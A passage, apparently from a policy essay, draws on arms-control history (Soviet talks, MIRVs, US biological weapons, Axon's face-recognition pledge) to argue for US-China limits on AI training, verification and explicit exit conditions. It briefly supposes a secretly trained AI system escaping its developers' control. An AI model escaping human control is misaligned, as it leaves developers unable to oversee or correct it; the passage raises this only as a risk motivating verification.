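The cases are only weak evidence that a rival would accept a joint limit, since nobody made the Soviet Union an offer that both sides could accept. They give better support for proposing a limit, as McCloy's committee urged for MIRVs. Making China an offer would put the United States at little disadvantage if it kept training models until China replied.

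Verification had little effect on the outcomes of the earlier cases, but it would matter more for AI than it did for biological weapons. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it still had nuclear weapons to rely on. No other weapon would make up for failing to detect a secretly trained AI system if it escaped its developers' control.

Finally, Axon's experience suggests that a restriction should state the conditions for ending it. The company's promise on face recognition stated none and lasted six years. One company's reversal is thin evidence, but the omission is easy to avoid. Altman and Brockman would let a laboratory pass each limit once it had adequate safeguards, but they have not yet said what would count as adequate.
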